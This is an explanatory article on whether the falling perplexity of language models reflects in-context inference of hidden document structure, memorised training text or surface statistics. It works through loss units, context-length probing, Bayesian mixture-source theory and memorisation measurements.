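# Does Falling Perplexity Show That Language Models Infer Hidden Structure From Context?

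## What perplexity measures and which falls are in dispute

A language model is a computer program that reads a text piece by piece and, at every point, gives a probability to each piece that could come next. Perplexity is the standard measure of how well it does this, and it is lower when the model gave more probability to the pieces that followed. Larger models generally have lower perplexity than smaller ones, and a given model usually has lower perplexity late in a document than near its start. Researchers disagree about why. Some think the model uses the part it has already read to infer unstated facts about the document, such as its topic or the rules it follows. Others attribute most of the improvement to stored training text or to the repetition of words.

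### Loss, perplexity and bits

The pieces are tokens: common words, fragments of rarer words and punctuation marks, all from a fixed list. The list that Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, used had 50,257 entries. A model's loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that token beforehand. A token with probability one half costs 0.69, and a token with probability one in a hundred costs 4.6. The loss on a text of $T$ tokens is the average over all of them:

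$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

The loss $L$ is in nats when the logarithms are natural, and perplexity is $e^L$. An average loss of 3.0 nats per token is therefore a perplexity of about 20, the same as if the model had assigned equal probability to 20 tokens, including the correct one, at every step.

Dividing by $\ln 2$ converts nats to bits, so 3.0 nats is 4.33 bits per token. Converting to bits per character also requires the length of a token. *Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) tested 80 models on newly published text gathered in July 2026 and found a median of 4.17 bytes per token for English encyclopedia articles. An unaccented letter takes up one byte, so the number of bytes in English text is close to the number of characters, and 4.33 bits per token is about 1.04 bits per character. The paper expresses the same quantity as a compression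 rate, the share of the original file size (eight bits per byte) that an ideal code built on the model's predictions would need. At 1.04 bits per character the rate is 13%, which is weak by current standards. The smallest of the 80 models, with 135 million parameters (the numbers, or weights, that training adjusts), reached 11.4% on those articles. The best, Gemma-4-31B, reached 7.0%, which by the same rough conversion is a perplexity of about 5.

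Bits per character are useful because perplexity depends on how the text is split into tokens. Among the 80 models, the average token in English encyclopedia text ranged from 3.6 to 4.5 bytes. At those extremes, two models that both score 1.04 bits per character would have perplexities of about 13 and 25, although they predict the text equally well. Perplexities are therefore comparable only between models that share a tokenizer, the program that splits the text.

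Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a fall of 0.1 nats lowers perplexity by about 9.5% wherever it starts. That is about two points when perplexity is 20 and less than one point when it is 7. Differences in loss and differences in perplexity can therefore rank the same two improvements in opposite orders.

### Hidden structure and in-context inference

A reader can usually tell from two sentences whether a page comes from a recipe or a court judgment, even if the page does not say which. Once the reader recognises a recipe, "flour" and "simmer" become more likely and "appellant" much less likely, even if the page has not yet used these words. The kind of document is an example of hidden structure, which is a fact about how a text came about that the text does not state but that affects what comes next. Other examples are topic, author, language and grammar. A model performs in-context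 inference when it narrows down such facts from earlier tokens of the same text while its weights stay fixed.

Probability theory gives a recipe for doing this well. Write $z$ for the hidden fact. The best prediction averages over what $z$ might be, with each possibility weighted by how well it fits the text so far:

$$p(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1:t}) = \sum_z p(z\mid x_{1:t})\,p(x_{t+1}\mid z, x_{1:t})$$

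In an invented example, the next word in a text is "flour", which has probability 0.02 if the document is a recipe and 0.0001 if it is a court judgment. A predictor that thinks the two kinds of document equally likely gives "flour" a probability of about 0.01, a loss of 4.6 nats. A predictor that is 99% sure the document is a recipe gives it nearly 0.02, a loss of 3.9 nats. The 0.7 nats saved come entirely from recognising the kind of document.

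In the literature, in-context learning is a broader term than in-context inference. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, separated two senses of it. In one, a user shows the model several worked examples of a task, such as translation, and the model continues with the next. In the other, in-context learning just means that loss falls as the model reads further into a text. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) similarly defines it widely, as any acquired ability to use earlier parts of a sequence to support later predictions, and counts simple memory of those parts as the low end of the range. In-context learning in this wide sense is a measurement, and in-context inference is one of several explanations for it.

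Three views compete:

- **Inference.** Loss falls through a document because the model narrows down what kind of source produced it, and larger models do this better.
- **Memorisation.** Larger models predict better because their weights hold more of the training text, so that more passages, names and phrases are a matter of recall.
- **Surface statistics.** Later text is easier because it repeats words and short sequences from earlier on, and counting or copying these accounts for most of the fall without any representation of what produced them.

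The disagreement is over how much each of these contributes to the fall in perplexity, and which of them explains why larger models do better. Nobody needs to hold that one of them accounts for the whole fall.

### Three falls that are easy to run together

Loss falls with model size and with training. Tan and colleagues fitted a curve to their 80 models in which the compression rate drops from about 8.5% at one billion parameters to 7.0% at ten billion, continuing a pattern that Kaplan and colleagues had found in older models. Loss also falls when the same model is given more of the document as context. Larger models may also gain more than smaller ones from the same extra context.

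Suppose a small model has a loss of 4.0 nats at the 50th token of a document and 3.7 at the 500th. If a large model has losses of 3.5 and 3.2, it is better at both positions but gains the same 0.3 nats from the intervening text. If its losses are 3.5 and 2.9, it gains twice as much, and there is an interaction. The choice of unit can change the conclusion. When both models gain 0.3 nats, the small model's perplexity drops by 14 points and the large model's by fewer than 9, so anyone counting perplexity points would conclude that the large model benefits less. Nats are the safer unit for this comparison because an equal drop in nats always multiplies the probability given to the text by the same factor.

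The fall in perplexity with model size is not by itself evidence for or against in-context inference. In *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) write the expected loss on a sequence as a sum with one term for each position. The figure usually reported is that sum or its average, which can fall because every term has fallen equally. A model that saw only the last few words would still improve with more parameters and data, because it could store better statistics about which words follow which. Kaplan and colleagues trained some models that could see only eight tokens back, and on the very earliest tokens even modest-sized ones beat their largest models with a 1,024-token context. A model can infer little about who wrote a document from eight tokens.

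The same separation appears during training, when prediction improves for a period before the model gets any measurable benefit from a longer context. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) reports that a language model's loss is the same at every position early in training, and only later becomes lower further into the text. By then the model has already learned the frequencies of single tokens and of pairs.

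The fall with context is different because the weights do not change between the 50th token and the 500th. Any improvement must come from the text in between or from a difference in the tokens themselves. If in-context inference happens, it would have to show up in this fall. If larger models are better at it, that advantage would show up in the interaction between model size and context. Neither result would prove inference, since repeated words also make later text easier to predict, but both are relevant to the question.

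An average over a whole text can hide differences between model designs at different positions in the text. Tan and colleagues compared Qwen3-8B, a Transformer (a design that can look back directly at each earlier token), with RWKV7-G1J-7.2B, a recurrent model, which carries forward a running summary. On scientific papers, the recurrent model's compression rate was slightly better between 1 and 2 kibibytes into the text (a kibibyte is 1,024 bytes), by 0.07 percentage points, but worse by 0.37 points between 16 and 32 kibibytes. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues found a similar pattern with LSTMs, an older recurrent design, which matched Transformers on early tokens but fell behind on later ones.

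### Why late tokens are not a fair comparison with early ones

The direct way to measure how loss falls with context is to plot loss by position, which is the average loss at the 1st token, the 2nd and so on across many texts. Olsson and colleagues reduced this curve to a single number by subtracting the average loss at the 50th token from the average loss at the 500th, so their score is negative when context helps. The token-loss difference is the same score with its sign reversed, so a larger value means a greater gain from context.

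They called the choice of tokens 50 and 500 somewhat arbitrary and reported that other choices left their conclusions unchanged. They started at 50 because, they noted, basic properties such as the language and the type of document are already settled by then. Inference as easy as the recipe reader's, which took only two sentences, is therefore over before the measurement begins, and the difference between tokens 50 and 500 captures only what the model gains afterwards.

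Perplexity falls substantially on longer texts. In the scientific papers that Tan and colleagues used, Qwen3-8B's compression rate fell by 1.7 percentage points between the 1–2 KiB stretch and the 16–32 KiB stretch. At around 4.3 bytes per token, that is roughly 0.4 nats per token, which cuts perplexity by about a third.

How much of the fall comes from context is less clear, because the content of a document also changes with position. A scientific paper opens with an abstract and an introduction, and its later pages are more likely to hold proofs, tables or a reference list, which have rigid formats. Riechers and colleagues show that when a source is stationary, meaning that its statistics are the same at every position, an ideal predictor's loss never rises as context grows. Real documents are not stationary, so a curve measured on them reflects both the benefit of more context and how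 easy or hard the later text is to predict.

Differences in document length make this worse. Only long documents have a 5,000th token, so the far end of the curve averages over a different set of texts from the near end. Suppose half the documents in a collection are news items of 300 tokens, with a loss of 3.5 throughout, and half are statutes of 3,000 tokens, with a loss of 2.5 throughout. The average loss is 3.0 at the 50th token and 2.5 at the 500th. The curve falls by half a nat even though more context did not improve prediction in either kind of text. Tan and colleagues divide at each byte position by the number of documents that reach it, which gives a correct average but does not hold the mixture of documents constant.

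A common way of preparing text happens to remove much of this problem. Cífka and Liutkus (2022) point out in *Black-box language model explanation by context length probing* that developers usually train large models on documents joined end to end and then cut into chunks of 1,024 or 2,048 tokens, regardless of where each document begins. If the test text is prepared the same way, the 500th token of a chunk is no more likely than the 50th to come from a list of references. However, some of the preceding tokens then belong to an unrelated document, which reduces any benefit from context.

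### Scoring the same tokens with more and less context

The cleaner remedy is to keep the target tokens fixed and change only how much of the preceding text the model is given. Cífka and Liutkus call this context-length probing and did it for every context length from 1 to 1,023 tokens. Running a model once over a passage yields a prediction after each token, the first with one token of context, the second with two, and so on. Sliding the window along by one token and running the model again gives each target a prediction at a different context length. After enough runs, every target far enough into the document has a loss for every context length. This takes about as many runs as the document has tokens, though moving the window in larger steps avoids most of them. The model must also be able to handle text that starts mid-document, which chunked training has prepared it to do.

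Cífka and Liutkus tried the method on only three models, of up to 6.1 billion parameters, and eight documents. In one example, from a novel, a man tells his hosts that his wife is mortally afraid of "birds", and the probability of "birds" rises sharply when the context reaches back far enough to include an owl that had swooped through the dining room. A rule that copies earlier words could not get "birds" from "owl", but a table of words that tend to occur together might, and so might something closer to following the story. On average, names in the context helped prediction more than other kinds of word did, though less so in the smallest model. Cífka and Liutkus suggested that larger models might be better at memorising names and using them to identify the topic, or simply better at copying them, so this result is consistent with all three explanations.

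Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?*, applied the same principle to six long books, repeatedly doubling the context from 2,000 tokens to 64,000. Over that range, the average loss for the model Yi fell from 2.105 to 2.015. The paper labels these figures perplexity, but its formula leaves out the exponential. Taken as nats, they correspond to perplexities of about 8.2 and 7.5. Scoring the same tokens before and after the first doubling showed that 52.6% became easier for Yi to predict and 43.7% became harder, a split that the small change in the average conceals.

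An average over all tokens can therefore hide changes in the few that need distant context. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) avoids this by picking out those tokens beforehand. A reference model, Llama-3.1-8B, scores each token in government reports of about 32,000 tokens twice, once with all the preceding text and once with only the preceding 4,096 tokens. Tokens that are easy to predict with the full text but much harder with the short window go into one group, and tokens that are easy either way go into another. The first group averages 466 tokens per report, or about 1.4% of the text, so a model could improve a great deal on it while its overall loss barely changed. The selection depends, however, on which tokens one particular model predicts well.

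Even when the scored tokens are held fixed, a fall in perplexity does not necessarily show that a model has inferred hidden structure. In *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language*, Barenholtz (2026) scored 30 tokens from the middle of each of 449 documents with between 0 and 1,024 tokens of preceding text, using only documents long enough to supply the full amount. Perplexity fell as context grew, but it fell at a similar rate on sequences of tokens drawn at random, where earlier tokens carry no information about which token comes next. A likely reason is that the model's predictions initially favor ordinary prose, and its loss falls once enough random tokens have shifted them away from it. This is arguably a very crude form of in-context inference, but it involves no structure in the sequence itself.

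Barenholtz scored the same targets after the same context in original and scrambled order, then subtracted the gain from the scrambled context from the gain from the original. The difference is close to zero on random sequences, but on natural language it stays positive out to nearly 1,000 tokens. The subtraction isolates the benefit of word order, which is narrower than the benefit of inference. A scrambled recipe is still recognisably a recipe and still contains every word that the real one repeats, so subtracting its gain removes the benefit of knowing the topic as well as the benefit of repetition.

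## The view that models infer hidden structure from the text so far

The best-known argument for this view starts from how much knowledge perfect text prediction would require. Gwern Branwen's essay on GPT-3, *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), describes the stages by which a model improves in training. An untrained model has a loss of 8 bits per character. Learning how often each letter occurs brings this down to about 5 bits, learning which words exist brings it to 3 or 4, and learning which words tend to appear together brings it just below 3. At around 2 bits, the model's sentences start to make sense. After that the gains become very small, because the remaining errors are rare and avoiding them often depends on using something much earlier in the text.

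One of Branwen's examples is a sentence in which Janelle eats ice cream because "she" likes sweet things. A model that has not learned which names go with which gender has to guess between "he" and "she", which adds one bit to its loss. Averaged over the sentence's roughly 70 characters, that is less than 0.02 bits per character, although no reader would miss the mistake. Calling someone alive and then, ten sentences later, dead adds less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character. Branwen put human performance at about 0.7 bits per character and argued that errors like these made up the remaining gap between models and people, which was more than 0.4 bits. To avoid them, a model would have to handle cause and effect, common sense and the motives of characters.

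Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, made a similar argument to Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker NVIDIA, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4. Alan Thompson's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023) transcribes the conversation. Sutskever imagined a detective novel full of clues in which, on the last page, the detective is about to name the culprit. Predicting the next word then means working out who did it. He claimed more generally that a model trained to predict the next word learns "some representation of the process that produced the text", a remark that NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023) also quotes. He similarly told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that predicting a token well means understanding "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token".

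The detective novel example shows why good prediction could require inference, but identifying the culprit would lower perplexity too little to see. Suppose the book has 100,000 tokens and ten suspects. A model that gives each suspect equal probability has a loss of 2.3 nats on the culprit's name, so solving the crime lowers the total loss by at most 2.3 nats, or 0.000023 nats per token. A model might also name the culprit without inference, because it had memorized the novel or learned which kinds of characters are usually guilty in detective novels.

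Branwen himself wrote that he had never found the argument convincing before GPT-3, since a model might need more text than exists, or might keep absorbing facts and phrases without ever getting to the harder material. We also can't conclude much from his human benchmark today. The best model in Tan and colleagues' comparison needed about 0.56 bits per byte on new encyclopedia articles, which is below the human figure of 0.7, but that figure comes from different text. Sutskever has since told Patel, in *Ilya Sutskever*, that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". It is therefore hard to say what level of loss would amount to understanding. A more exact version of the argument leaves understanding aside and covers only how an ideal predictor's loss must change with context.

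### What the lowest possible loss requires at each position

Let $p$ stand for the true probabilities of the source that produces the texts and $q$ for the model's. The model's expected loss on a text of $T$ tokens is a sum with one term per position, and each term has two parts:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t, \qquad c_t = h_t + d_t$$

Here $h_t$ is the conditional entropy of token $t$ given the tokens before it, which is the average loss of a predictor that knows the source's true probabilities. The other part, $d_t$, is the model's extra loss because $q$ differs from $p$ (the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, averaged over contexts). Since $d_t$ is never negative, the model's average loss at that position is at least $h_t$.

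The predictor with $q = p$ reaches the floor at every position. A model therefore gains nothing overall by doing worse at late positions to do better at early ones, and the total loss is at its minimum only when the loss at every position is at its floor. If the floor falls as context grows, the loss of a model that has reached the minimum must fall in the same way.

For a stationary source, the floor cannot rise:

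$$h_{t+1} = H(X_{t+1}\mid X_1,\dots,X_t) \;\le\; H(X_{t+1}\mid X_2,\dots,X_t) = h_t$$

The inequality holds because discarding the first token cannot help an ideal predictor on average. The equality holds because the remaining context has $t-1$ tokens, as many as the predictor has one position earlier, and the statistics do not depend on position.

From this, Riechers and colleagues conclude that in-context learning, in the broad sense of loss that falls as the text goes on, needs no special explanation. Any model trained well enough on next-token prediction will show it, whatever its design, as long as more context makes the source easier to predict. Independent tosses of one known coin don't meet this condition, because earlier tosses carry no information about later ones, so the lowest achievable loss stays constant.

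For some sources, the ideal loss falls as context grows even though there is hardly anything hidden to infer. Riechers and colleagues use one that emits 0s and 1s but never two 1s in a row. If 0 and 1 are equally likely after a 0, the ideal loss is 0.637 nats on the first symbol and 0.462 on every later one. The whole fall comes from looking back one symbol, so a table of symbol pairs would capture it. The ideal loss can keep falling over hundreds of tokens only if the source has a longer memory.

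### Sources that pick their rules once per text

The clearest case of long memory is a mixture source, which picks one of several generating processes for each text and keeps to it. Suppose it picks process $c$ with probability $\pi_c$. Its probability for a text is then the sum of $\pi_c\,p_c(x_{1:t})$ over all the processes. Dividing the probability of $t+1$ tokens by the probability of the first $t$ gives the prediction for the next one. It is the same weighted average as in the recipe example, with the process as the hidden fact and with these weights:

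$$w_c = \frac{\pi_c\,p_c(x_{1:t})}{\sum_{c'}\pi_{c'}\,p_{c'}(x_{1:t})}$$

The weight $w_c$ is the posterior probability of process $c$, meaning its probability given the text so far. The averaging formula follows from the definition of conditional probability applied to a mixture, so it holds regardless of how a predictor works. Any system that predicts a mixture source perfectly therefore gives the same predictions as one that uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each process.

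A bag with two coins illustrates the effect. One coin lands heads with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. Each text records repeated flips of one coin drawn at random. Before the first flip, heads and tails are equally likely, so the ideal loss is $\ln 2$, or 0.693 nats. If the first flip is heads, the odds are 9 to 1 that the coin is the one that favors heads, and the probability of another head is $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$. The expected loss on the second flip is the entropy of an 82–18 split, which is 0.471 nats.

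If the first two flips match, which happens with probability 0.82, the odds become 81 to 1 and the expected loss on the third flip is 0.346. If they differ, which happens with probability 0.18, the evidence cancels and the expected loss is 0.693 again. Averaged over both cases, the expected loss is 0.408.

| Flip | Ideal loss (nats) | Excess over 0.325 | Running total of excess |
|---|---|---|---|
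| 1 | 0.693 | 0.368 | 0.368 |
| 2 | 0.471 | 0.146 | 0.514 |
| 3 | 0.408 | 0.083 | 0.598 |
| 4 | 0.366 | 0.041 | 0.639 |
| 5 | 0.349 | 0.024 | 0.663 |
| Limit | 0.325 | 0 | 0.693 |

The limit of 0.325 nats is the entropy of a coin whose bias is known. More context can't bring the loss below this limit, because each flip is still random. A predictor that ignored earlier flips could do no better than 0.693 nats per flip, or 69.3 nats over 100 flips, compared with 33.2 for the ideal predictor.

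Now suppose the bag holds coins of every bias from 0 to 1, all equally likely. After $k$ heads in $n$ flips, the posterior average probability of another head is $(k+1)/(n+2)$. The loss tends to 0.5 nats, the average entropy of a coin from this bag. Riechers and colleagues show that for large $n$ the excess after $n$ flips is about $1/(2n)$ nats, so doubling the number of flips halves the excess. After 100 flips it is about 0.005 nats. The approximation is less accurate for short contexts. After 10 flips it gives 0.05 nats, while the exact value is 0.039.

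The decline is slower than in the two-coin case because the predictor has to estimate a number instead of choosing between two well-separated alternatives. Wrong early guesses can also raise the loss. If the coin is fair, the expected loss climbs from 0.693 nats on the first flip to 0.765 on the third, because the first results make the coin look biased, and then falls back towards 0.693. The rule that the ideal loss never rises applies to the average over everything a stationary source produces, so a rise on one type of text is not evidence against inference.

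### How much there is to gain from the past

The excess entropy of a source is the amount by which the ideal predictor's loss exceeds its eventual level, summed over all positions. For a stationary source, this equals the information the past provides about the future. For the two coins it is one bit (0.693 nats), the information needed to identify the coin in use. The first five flips account for almost 96% of it.

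With coins of every bias, the accumulated excess grows without limit. The terms $1/(2n)$ add up to roughly $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln n$, and the exact total is about 1.9 nats after 100 flips and 3.0 after 1,000. Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby (2001), in *Predictability, complexity and learning*, showed that this logarithmic growth is typical of sources with a fixed number of unknown parameters, and that its coefficient is proportional to that number. They illustrated this with simulated chains of a billion spins, each pointing up or down and influencing others. When the strength of the influence between neighbours was fixed, only the last spin helped to predict the next, and the excess stayed constant. When they redrew the strength every 400,000 spins, longer stretches gave better estimates of its current value, and the excess grew logarithmically. When they also let distant spins influence one another,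 there were many strengths to learn, and the excess grew as a power of the length of the stretch. They saw hints that language is this last kind of source.

The same accounting limits how much of a fall in loss one hidden fact can explain. Suppose a predictor that knew the kind of document would have the same expected loss at every position, as it does with coins. The ideal excess then never rises from one position to the next, and it adds up to at most the entropy of the hidden fact, so at the 50th token it is at most one-fiftieth of that entropy. If the fact is which of 36 equally likely genres the text belongs to, its entropy is 3.6 nats, and identifying the genre can lower the loss by at most 0.07 nats after the 50th token. A fall of 0.3 nats after that point would need at least 15 nats of hidden information, equivalent to a choice among more than three million equally likely possibilities.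 In real documents, knowing the genre may help more at some positions than at others, so the limit is only a guide. It suggests that if inference accounts for a large late fall, the model must be inferring many particulars of the document as well as its broad type.

### From coins to documents

Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *An Explanation of In-Context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, applied the idea of a mixture to documents. In their theory, each document has a single concept throughout, which sets the transition probabilities of a hidden Markov model, a source that moves between unseen states and emits a token at each step. Short biographies, for instance, tend to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. Someone who recognised this pattern could predict the next person's nationality even without having seen that person's biography in that format. A model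 trained on many such documents lowers its loss by identifying the concept early.

Xie and colleagues wanted to explain why a model can also continue a list of examples such as "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was". Biographies do not normally jump from one person's nationality to another person's name, so the list is improbable under every concept the model has learned. They considered the ratio of the list's probability under a wrong concept to its probability under the right one. Each example adds evidence for the right concept, and each unnatural jump can distort the ratio by a limited amount. If the evidence per example is larger than the distortion, the ratio shrinks towards zero as examples accumulate, and the posterior average converges on the right concept. Longer examples help because every token in them, including those in the question part,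 adds evidence.

The theorem assumes that the model matches the distribution of its training text exactly, so it describes an ideal predictor given an unusual context. Experiments must show how far it applies to trained networks. Xie and colleagues also trained networks on a small artificial dataset, and the networks failed to learn from examples when all the training documents shared one concept, as the theory would suggest. Larger networks did better on the examples than smaller ones that had reached the same loss in training, which the theory does not explain. Average loss on ordinary documents evidently does not measure some differences in how networks use context.

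*Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber, 2026) deals more directly with what a transformer can learn, using artificial text that combines a linguistic function shared by all documents with a context function that the source draws afresh for each one. The linguistic function explains why "the weather was" continues with "nice" or "bad" rather than "cat", whatever the document is about. The context function makes "beer" more likely than "three course menu" after "ordered a" if the scene is a bar. A model can learn the linguistic function from all its training documents, but it can get the context function only from the current document.

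Counting word sequences within that document would be a poor way to do so, because in a text of 2,000 tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000, the average vocabulary item occurs 0.04 times. Kong and colleagues therefore assume that words with similar meanings have similar effects, so evidence about one word is also evidence about similar words. For text of this kind, they prove an upper limit on the gap between a transformer that minimises its training loss and a predictor that knows the context function. The limit depends on the number and length of the training documents and the vocabulary size, among other things. They present their model of text as a starting point for theory, not a realistic generator, because it cannot make most words as improbable as they are in real sentences.

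### Summed loss as the length of a message

A further argument for inference comes from data compression. Suppose a sender transmits a sequence to a receiver, and both use the same learning procedure. The sender encodes the first item using predictions made without any data. Both then update their predictions on that item, and the sender uses the updated predictions to encode the second. They repeat this for each later item. An item with predicted probability $p$ takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits. The sender never has to transmit the predictions, because the receiver can reproduce them from the items already received.

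This is prequential coding, and the length of the message is the sum of the losses, which is the area under the curve of loss by position. Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor*, point out that training a language model already minimises this length. The weights act as the learning procedure, and the network's activity in response to the context acts as the model learned so far. A learner that quickly finds a good description of the sequence has a smaller area under its curve.

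The ideal message for 100 flips from the two-coin bag averages 47.9 bits. Identifying the coin first takes one bit, and encoding the flips using its known bias then takes an average of 46.9 bits, which gives the same total. The excess entropy is therefore in effect the number of bits needed to describe the rule, and the remaining loss is the number needed to encode the randomness that the rule leaves. Since a simple rule has a short description, Elmoznino and colleagues argue that minimising the summed loss favours learners that find simple rules fitting the context. They also report, from experiments on artificial tasks, that sequence models trained by current methods are prone to underfitting and can fail on new kinds of task, so training does not always produce the inference that its objective favours.

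### From an ideal predictor to a trained model

The mathematics describes how an ideal predictor's loss must behave. Applying it to a trained model requires knowing how close the model's loss is to the ideal loss $h_t$, which nobody knows for real text. For example, a model's loss might fall from 3.5 nats at the 50th token to 3.2 at the 500th. That is consistent with an ideal loss that falls from 3.4 to 3.1, which would mean the model is making nearly full use of the context, or with one that falls from 3.0 to 2.0, which would mean it is missing most of what the context offers.

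On a stationary source, a fall in perplexity that continues over hundreds of tokens shows that the model uses text from far back. A model that could see only the last eight tokens would have a flat curve once eight were available. But the fall does not show what the model takes from the earlier text. Suppose one writer's letters are always about boats and another's are always about horses. Recognising the writer and recognising the subject then lead to the same predictions and so the same loss. Kong and colleagues observe that a modeller may even do without a hidden variable. The bar story can have a hidden context, "friends in a bar", that makes "beer" likely, or the word "bar" can affect later words directly. Their choice to model text with a hidden context is not evidence about what a trained network does.

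Riechers and colleagues give an example in which copying and inference are even harder to tell apart. Half of the texts are about a Mr. Dursley and half about a Mr. Wonka. An ideal predictor can identify the kind of text after the first occurrence of a name. A mechanism that finds the previous "Mr." and repeats the word that followed it would predict the later names just as well. Riechers and colleagues describe this copying as a way of telling the two sources apart. Someone who holds the surface-statistics view would call it only copying, and the loss on the names is consistent with both descriptions.

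A model can also reach the lowest possible expected loss without containing anything that looks like a probability distribution over hidden causes. Suppose every coin bias is equally likely. A program that counts $k$ heads in $n$ flips and outputs $(k+1)/(n+2)$ as the probability of heads on the next flip achieves this loss. It stores no list of possible biases with weights, although its tally contains all the information from the flips needed to calculate those weights.

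An ideal predictor must, however, preserve every difference between contexts that affects the probabilities of future tokens. Riechers and colleagues group together all contexts that give the same probabilities for the entire future. Two contexts may give the same probabilities for the next token but different ones for the token after it, so a predictor that treated them as the same would eventually do worse. A recurrent model has to carry these differences forward in its running summary, while a transformer can recover them from the earlier tokens. The argument shows which information must be available, but not what form it takes inside the network. Riechers and colleagues also trained small networks on artificial sources of this kind and found that loss by position approached the calculated curve, but this result also concerns the networks' predictions rather than their internal form.

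The compression argument does not rule out memorisation. Elmoznino and colleagues note that a complete message would also have to include the learning procedure, which for a language model means the weights. A model that had stored a text in its weights could encode it in almost no bits without inferring anything from the context. Elmoznino and colleagues guard against this by training over many different datasets, so that memorising any one of them helps little. A large language model's test text may overlap with its training text, so a short code is evidence of inference only to the extent that the weights do not already contain the passage.

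## The view that larger models have memorised more text

A larger model could have lower perplexity just because it has room to store more passages. Suppose a small model has a loss of 3.0 nats on every token of a test set, and a larger model does no better except on the 5% of tokens it has memorised, which it predicts with almost no loss. The larger model's average loss is about 0.95 × 3.0, or 2.85 nats, so its perplexity is about 17 instead of 20, although it would predict new text no better.

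Memorisation can also make loss fall with context. The opening words of a passage may fit many documents, so they do not identify which stored passage, if any, the text comes from. A longer prefix fits fewer of them, and once it fits only one, the model can reproduce the rest. A long prefix helps more when a model has stored more passages, so larger models would also benefit more from context. So in principle, memorisation can produce every kind of fall in loss that inference can.

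### Extracting training text

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, looked for both effects in the GPT-Neo models, which range from 125 million to 6 billion parameters and were trained on the Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of text. They gave each model the start of a passage from the Pile and had it continue with the most probable token at each step. They counted a passage as extractable if the model's next 50 tokens matched the original exactly. Their sample of about 500,000 passages included many that appear hundreds of times in the Pile, because a random sample would contain too few of them to study.

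A tenfold increase in parameters raised the share of passages that could be extracted by 19 percentage points. For the largest model, the share was 33% with a 50-token prefix and 65% with a 450-token prefix. Passages with more copies in the training data were also easier to extract. Better guessing explains little of the growth with size, because Carlini and colleagues found no comparable growth when they gave the same prompts to GPT-2 models, which had been trained on a different collection of web text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases, while the GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%.

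The sample favours duplicates, so these shares are much higher than they would be for ordinary training text. When Carlini and colleagues drew passages at random and supplied 950 tokens of prefix, the largest GPT-Neo model completed 7% of them and the smallest 4%. If the loss on the extra 3% of passages fell from 3.0 nats per token to zero, the average loss on training text would fall by 0.09 nats per token for a 48-fold increase in model size. The estimate is rough because a passage that a model recalls with one mistake has a low loss but does not count as extractable.

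Requiring an exact match can also magnify small changes in accuracy. If every token had the same independent chance of matching, that chance would only have to rise from 97.8% to 99.1% for the share of complete 50-token matches to go from 33% to 65%. A large rise in extraction can therefore occur without a large fall in loss.

### How much text fits in the weights

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured storage directly. They trained small models, of 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on sequences of 64 tokens drawn uniformly at random from a list of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits and there is no general pattern to learn, so any loss below 11 bits per token must come from storing the sequences. As the training set grew, the total amount stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of the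 weights from 16 to 32 bits barely changed this limit.

Morris and colleagues mention a recent 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens. If the same limit applies at that size, the model can store 28.8 billion bits, or 0.002 bits per training token. If the training data has no duplicates, storing text could lower the average loss over the whole training set by at most 0.0013 nats per token.

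Duplication loosens this limit, because a model has to store a repeated passage only once. At 3.0 nats (4.33 bits) per token, 28.8 billion bits can store about 6.7 billion distinct tokens. For these to make up 5% of the training text, each would have to occur about 113 times, and storing them would use the model's entire capacity. A 5% share is therefore implausible for the whole training set, but a test set of famous books or software licences could easily contain a larger share of stored text.

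With real text, Morris and colleagues had to separate memorisation of a passage from general knowledge of the language. They used a reference model trained on much more text to represent that general knowledge, and counted how many fewer bits the model under study needed to encode the passage. When the training set was small, models mostly memorised its examples. Loss on unseen text rose as the training set approached the model's capacity, then fell rapidly once the set exceeded it. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model that cannot store each example separately has to use what the examples have in common.

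They also measured extraction on this carefully deduplicated text. With very small training sets, the models completed every training sequence from its first 32 tokens. As the sets grew, the success rate fell until it nearly equalled the rate on sequences outside the training set. By then, completing a training sequence was no longer evidence that the model had stored it.

### Telling recall from knowledge of the language

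A model can count from 1 to 1,000 without having stored a text that does so. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, therefore compare a model's loss on a training string with the lowest loss it reaches on that string when they leave it out of training. They count the string as memorised only if the first loss is lower, and score the memorisation as the proportional difference:

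$$m = \frac{L_{\text{out}} - L_{\text{in}}}{L_{\text{out}}}$$

If a string's loss is 0.5 nats when the training set includes it and at best 2.0 nats when it doesn't, its score is 0.75. If the best loss without it were also 0.5 nats, the score would be zero, no matter how well the model could recite the string.

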